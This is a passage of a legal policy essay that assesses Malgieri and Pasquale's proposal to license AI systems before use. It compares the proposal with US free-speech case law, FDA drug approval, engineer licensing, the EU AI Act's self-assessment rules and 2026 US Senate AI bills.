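Other differences are harder to remove. A parade permit can keep two marches from using the same street at once, but companies analyzing the same data don't get in each other's way. A city that refuses a march can offer another day, while an insurer refused a license could not draw the inference at all. The authority would also be judging what a company was trying to find out, whereas a city may not refuse a parade because of its message.

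Pasquale's presumption of unlawfulness raises a further problem because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. The Chicago ruling excused permit laws from the *Freedman* rules only where they apply regardless of content, so the proposal again depends on whether a court sees the license as neutral. A requirement to store data securely is probably neutral, because it applies whatever the data reveal, but a requirement to have an approved purpose probably is not.

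### Clearview, computer code and credit scores

Pasquale's best American precedent is a lawsuit against Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The American Civil Liberties Union, which usually defends speech against regulation, sued the company under an Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview claimed a First Amendment right to gather and analyze the images. On 27 August 2021 an Illinois trial court held that the law was content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. Pasquale adds that such databases can themselves suppress speech, since people may stay away from a protest if the police can get their names and addresses from a face scan.

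That is a strong reason to regulate Clearview, but the ruling does not support a license. The Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent, an approach Pasquale considers inadequate. It does not let officials decide which purposes are good enough. The parties settled in 2022, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Pasquale also cites Canadian privacy commissioners, who rejected Clearview's free-expression claim entirely, but an American court would not have to follow them.

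A January 2025 decision of the US Supreme Court supports Pasquale's proposal somewhat. The Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data on Americans. So preventing mass data collection can count as a content-neutral aim. But that law targeted a foreign adversary, and it did not require an agency to judge applications one by one.

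Pasquale also argues that data processing is not language in the ordinary sense. He borrows the media scholar Mark Andrejevic's idea that computer code is "operational". A listener has to work out what a speaker means, whereas data entered into a computer system take effect at once. This is true of software that automatically rejects a loan application, but not of a report telling a doctor that her patient may have Parkinson's, which she must interpret like any other statement. Blackman (2013), in *What Happens if Data Is Speech?*, proposed a test that covers both cases, under which an algorithm's output gets more protection the more a human is involved in it.

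Chatbots fit the operational theory poorly, because they produce ordinary sentences. Responding to writers who want free-speech rights for robots, Malgieri and Pasquale argue that machines should not have them. But a court can protect the company that built a chatbot, or the people who want to read its answers, without granting the machine any rights. The courts have not settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

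The last reply draws on credit law. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, credit bureaus must stop reporting most arrests and unpaid debts after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. Pasquale notes that nobody has successfully challenged these limits as restrictions on speech. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to score people by race, sex, religion or receipt of public assistance. Several states stop employers from using credit scores, and California, Hawaii and Massachusetts stop car insurers from using them.

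This is his most convincing reply, because these laws already do much of what he wants. They bar companies from using certain facts against people, and they have lasted for decades even though the First Amendment covers credit data. As the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) points out, the Court in *Sorrell* cited its own earlier view that a "credit report is speech". But unlike his proposed license, the two acts don't require a lender to ask a federal official for permission before it builds a scoring system.

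The credit laws suggest a safer design for the United States. Congress could license the systems that make decisions about people, such as an insurer's software for accepting or rejecting customers, and leave the underlying analysis unlicensed. Refusing someone insurance is an act with legal consequences, and governments routinely regulate such acts. Before using the software on applicants, the insurer would have to prove that it did not take any sign of Parkinson's into account. But the insurer could still calculate the risk and sell the result to someone whose decisions needed no license.

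## Comparison with drug approval, professional licenses and the EU AI Act

Governments already require permission before a company sells a new medicine or a person practices as a doctor, and the EU AI Act requires a check before a company sells high-risk AI. These three sets of rules differ in what they cover, who must prove what, who checks the proof and what happens afterwards.

| | Pasquale's license | US drug approval | US medical license | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
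|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A system or data practice, for a stated purpose | A drug, for stated medical uses | A person, for medical practice in general | A system, for its intended purpose |
| Who must prove what | The provider: that the system is lawful | The manufacturer: that the drug is safe and effective | The applicant: training and competence | The provider: that the system meets the Act's requirements |
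| Who checks | A public authority, perhaps with outside testers | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A state board, usually with a majority of doctors | In most listed areas, the provider itself |
| What happens afterwards | Possible audits and renewals, plus penalties and lawsuits | Reports of side effects, further studies, possible withdrawal | Renewal, complaints, discipline, possible loss of the license | Monitoring, incident reports, inspections, fines, possible recall |

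### Drug approval

Malgieri and Pasquale mention drug approval only in their notes, although it is the best-known system of the kind they want and Tutt had already based a proposal on it. Before testing a drug on people, an American company must send its plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. The company usually starts with a few dozen volunteers and ends with hundreds or thousands of patients, some of whom get a placebo or an existing treatment. To sell the drug, the company must present substantial evidence that it works for a particular condition and that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA approves the drug for that use, and the company may not advertise it for others.

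Many AI tools skipped this stage during the Covid-19 pandemic. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, recounts that developers produced hundreds of tools within months to diagnose patients or predict how the disease would progress. One team built, tested and deployed its tool in four weeks. Researchers later reviewed 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals were already relying on some of the tools. Requiring trial evidence would probably have stopped most of them.

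The analogy with drug approval is weaker for AI that changes. A drug is a fixed substance, so doctors can learn a good deal from a trial on 3,000 patients about how it will affect the next million. A provider, however, can retrain its hiring software overnight. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a 2023 study that found ChatGPT had become much worse at identifying prime numbers. If an authority had licensed ChatGPT based on its earlier results, those results would soon have been out of date.

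American rules for medical devices offer a partial solution. Since December 2022, the FDA has had statutory power to approve a device together with a plan for changing it, so that the maker needs new permission only for changes outside the plan. This makes device regulation a better model for AI than drug approval, but device regulation is also less demanding. Most AI devices reach the market because their makers show that the devices resemble one already on sale, often without a clinical trial.

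AI also has more uses than a drug, and Pasquale wants his license to control them. Drug approval does little to control use. Once a drug is on sale, doctors may lawfully prescribe it for conditions the FDA never considered, and they often do. An FDA-style trial would show whether the Parkinson's program detects the disease, but not whether a clinic or an insurer should be allowed to run it. A trial also could not determine which of the conflicting measures of fairness a hiring program ought to meet.

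Malgieri and Pasquale borrow their funding model from drug regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA to review their applications. In the 2025 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million, and fees now cover most of the agency's work on human drugs. Fees on that scale would greatly reduce the staff shortage that is a problem for the licensing proposal, but they also make an agency depend on the companies it regulates. Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over targets such as the speed of its reviews.

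Even a well-funded agency with trial evidence makes mistakes. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck withdrew it five years later, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then some 20 million Americans had taken it. Regulators would sometimes license AI products that later prove harmful too, which is a good reason to keep monitoring licensed products.

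### Licensing the engineer

A medical license covers a person's judgment, so a surgeon does not need the state's permission for each operation. Pasquale defended this trust in professional judgment in his 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics*, whose first law is that AI should complement professionals and not replace them. He wants doctors, teachers and other experts to help decide how AI enters their work. Warnings from the Parkinson's program, for example, would go to a doctor, who would judge whether to test the patient. This approach gives people less protection in fields that have no licensed profession, such as hiring.

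In a 2025 Washington University Law Review article, Sharma proposes creating a new profession by licensing the engineers who build commercial AI. A federal board would define the work, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who broke them. Academic research and open-source work would not need a license.

Sharma's model for responsibility comes from the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. One engineer argued that a colleague should have caught the faulty design. A professional committee rejected this argument and held that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would similarly make one engineer responsible for an AI product, from its training data to its final tests.

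Licensing individual engineers would also help them resist their employers. An AI company could not order a licensed engineer to skip a required test, just as a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean neglecting them. Engineers could take their licenses with them if they left to found a competitor. Sharma argues that licensing companies or models would instead keep talent at the biggest firms, which is an objection to Pasquale's design.

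This proposal would do much more about bad engineering, such as the Covid tools, than about bad purposes. An engineer may do good work in building an accurate test for Parkinson's, which an insurer then misuses to turn people away. A professional code could forbid engineers to build tests for that purpose, but the insurer could buy one made for clinics. Sharma also concedes that creating a profession could take years. The standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which she holds up as a model, took thousands of experts six years.

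Medicine licenses doctors and approves the drugs they prescribe. AI law could also do both, with licensed engineers vouching for the files their companies submit. That would help an authority that lacked the money and staff to check every detail itself. But state medical boards are also short of money and staff, and Sharma reports that they tolerate poor care as a result.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

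Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some of the requirements are hard to defend. Sharma quotes a finding that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Critics conclude that licensing often serves to keep competitors out. A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Sharma would give her proposed board as many members from outside the profession as from within it, and might let a separate agency enforce the standards. Antitrust law can also help. In 2015 the Supreme Court let federal regulators act against a North Carolina board, run mainly by dentists, that had driven non-dentists out of teeth whitening.

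Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, directs the objection at Malgieri and Pasquale. Zhang argues that companies already have a reason to reduce harmful, biased and false output, because users can compare a chatbot with its rivals, search engines and newspapers. In Zhang's view, a license would add little to this incentive and would create an "insurmountable" barrier for many newcomers, weakening the competition that keeps incumbents careful.

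Zhang's argument covers only what chatbots write, and even there Zhang accepts that competition may not protect privacy or copyright. The argument does not apply to most of Pasquale's examples, because the person harmed is not the customer. An applicant rejected by hiring software cannot switch to different software. The employer can, but may be satisfied with it. Zhang also does not measure how high the barrier would be. The worry is still reasonable, since large companies can afford lawyers and long delays more easily than start-ups can. Zhang finds it interesting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for licenses in 2023. Malgieri and Pasquale treat such calls from developers as support for their proposal, but an established company might also welcome a rule that its rivals could not afford to meet.

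Mingdong He raises a more basic objection in *Floors and Ceilings*, an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *He on a Hohfeldian Analysis of AI Governance* (2026). The article builds on the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who classified legal relations in the 1910s. A rule such as "test your product for bias" is a floor because it imposes a definite duty, and a company that performs the duty is safe. A license is a ceiling because it gives officials a power over the legal position of others, even people who have done nothing wrong. The article argues that such powers are hard to limit by drafting, attractive targets for capture and hard to scale back.

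This describes the presumption of unlawfulness accurately. A careful provider would be in the same position as a careless one until the authority decided. But the same is true of a learner driver, and few people object to driving tests, because the test is short and its criteria are public. The objection is more serious for Malgieri and Pasquale because they leave open the grounds for refusing a license. The article also uses the GDPR's effect on the market to show that ceilings favor incumbents, but the GDPR consists mostly of floors. If the GDPR helped large companies, ordinary duties can do so too. The article does not reject licensing in every case. It compares drug approval, genetic engineering and aviation to determine when a ceiling is justified.

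Malgieri and Pasquale's plan would start with the largest companies and put lighter duties on most small ones. This answers much of Zhang's objection, because incumbents would bear most of the cost at first. But a growing company would still face the full cost just as it began to threaten its larger rivals, and a small company with a risky product might face it from the start.

Graduated duties would not reduce regulatory capture and could make it worse, because in its early years the authority would deal almost entirely with the largest companies and depend on their fees. Clear grounds for refusal, deadlines and a right of appeal would do more to limit both capture and the power that Mingdong He describes.

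### Who checks a system under the AI Act

Malgieri and Pasquale start from the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which they call a "timid" ex ante model. The final Act keeps the draft's basic procedure. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system.

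The two authors write that "specific assessment bodies" carry out this check, and they describe it as a form of administrative pre-authorization. That is wrong for most of the systems on the Act's list, as it was for the draft. Under Article 43, providers assess themselves in seven of the list's eight areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and health insurance, policing, migration, and justice and elections. In the eighth, biometrics, providers may also assess themselves if they have fully applied official technical standards, but otherwise need an outside body. Independent checks are normal mainly for AI in products such as medical devices, which already needed them under other EU laws.

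Under the self-assessment in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the product and will monitor it as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration, on its sole responsibility, that the system conforms to the Act. A company selling CV-scoring software could do all this without any official reading the documentation. An authority may later demand the documentation, order a recall or impose a fine, but by then employers may have used the software on thousands of applicants.

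This is self-certification rather than licensing. The provider must keep evidence, much as controllers must under the GDPR, but also judges whether that evidence is good enough. Malgieri and Pasquale are more accurate later, when they write that the draft imposed no "justificatory requirement" on high-risk AI. The earlier mistake matters because they plan to extend the Act's scope and add principles to it. If providers continued to assess themselves, those changes would lengthen their declarations without requiring them to get a license.

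The Act contains some real licenses. When an outside body must certify a system in a listed area, the certificate lasts at most four years and the body can withdraw it. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public generally need advance authorization from a judge or an independent authority for each use. They may use it to search for a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, but not for a suspect in an ordinary burglary. These limits settle cases that Pasquale's proportionality test leaves open, and they bind the police force as well as the company that sold the software.

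The Act also requires a provider to get the authority's approval for a test plan before trying a listed high-risk system in real-world conditions. In some countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. A company may therefore need permission to test its hiring software on applicants, even though it can sell the software without permission.

### The three complaints about the draft

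Malgieri and Pasquale complained that the draft EU AI Act covered too little. It required only disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and most systems that detect emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The final Act classified emotion detection and sorting by sensitive traits as high-risk, and banned some uses, such as reading workers' emotions without a medical or safety reason. It also added the pricing of life and health insurance to the high-risk list, so a health insurer's Parkinson's predictor would be high-risk.

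Ordinary chatbots are still subject mainly to disclosure duties. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind them, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, but no model needs approval before release. Replika could therefore launch today without a conformity assessment. The final Act also lets a provider decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons and cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people, such as CV-scoring software.

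They also complained that the draft left out fairness, privacy and data protection, and said little about discrimination. The final Act lists fairness in its preamble among principles that companies may adopt voluntarily, but does not make it a condition of sale. It is stronger on discrimination. Providers must look for harmful bias in their data and take steps to correct it, and they may use sensitive data for this purpose under strict safeguards. This permission eases the conflict in the Article 5 test between collecting little data and checking for discrimination.

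Annex V now requires the provider to declare that a system using personal data complies with the GDPR. This formally meets the complaint, but Annex VI gives the provider no procedure for verifying the declaration. Article 27 also requires some organizations that use high-risk AI, including public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers, to assess its impact. Before first use, they must describe who could be harmed and what they will do about it, and send the results to an authority, but they need not wait for a reply. Most private employers are exempt from Article 27.

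The complaint about secrecy has held up best. Article 78 still requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the documentation they receive. Article 49 requires most providers to join a register, which the public can consult except for entries on policing and migration. The public entries give a system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and a copy of the declaration of conformity, but not the evidence supporting that declaration.

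Article 86 gives people a right to a clear account of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a human made the final choice. The woman with the gap in her CV could use it to learn that the gap had counted against her, but not to see the provider's tests for bias against women.

Self-assessment also relies heavily on technical standards written by private organizations, because a provider's system is presumed to comply if it follows the official ones. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that such organizations were poorly equipped to deal with civil rights. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that these organizations would need investment and more powers, but would use them until better institutions exist. This compromise is risky, because industry experts do much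 of the drafting and could weaken the requirements before any regulator applied them.

The standards were also late, which was a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for listed areas were due to apply in August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

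While the EU AI Act's rules are delayed, companies can go on selling systems that nobody has assessed. Under a licensing law already in force, a late decision would instead keep the product off the market, whether it was dangerous or useful.

### American bills in 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill on the most advanced AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could have blocked the release of certain models, and the company would then have had to challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also have been able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The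 Next Web, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which would have required the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model. Both drafts would have let companies release a model unless the government intervened, but Anthropic's put the burden of proof on the government.

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Anthropic said in October that it would rewrite a passage overriding state laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the main proposals by 4 December were three other bills. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would reverse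 the presumption as Pasquale wants, but for the most advanced models rather than the hiring, credit and insurance software that concerns him most.
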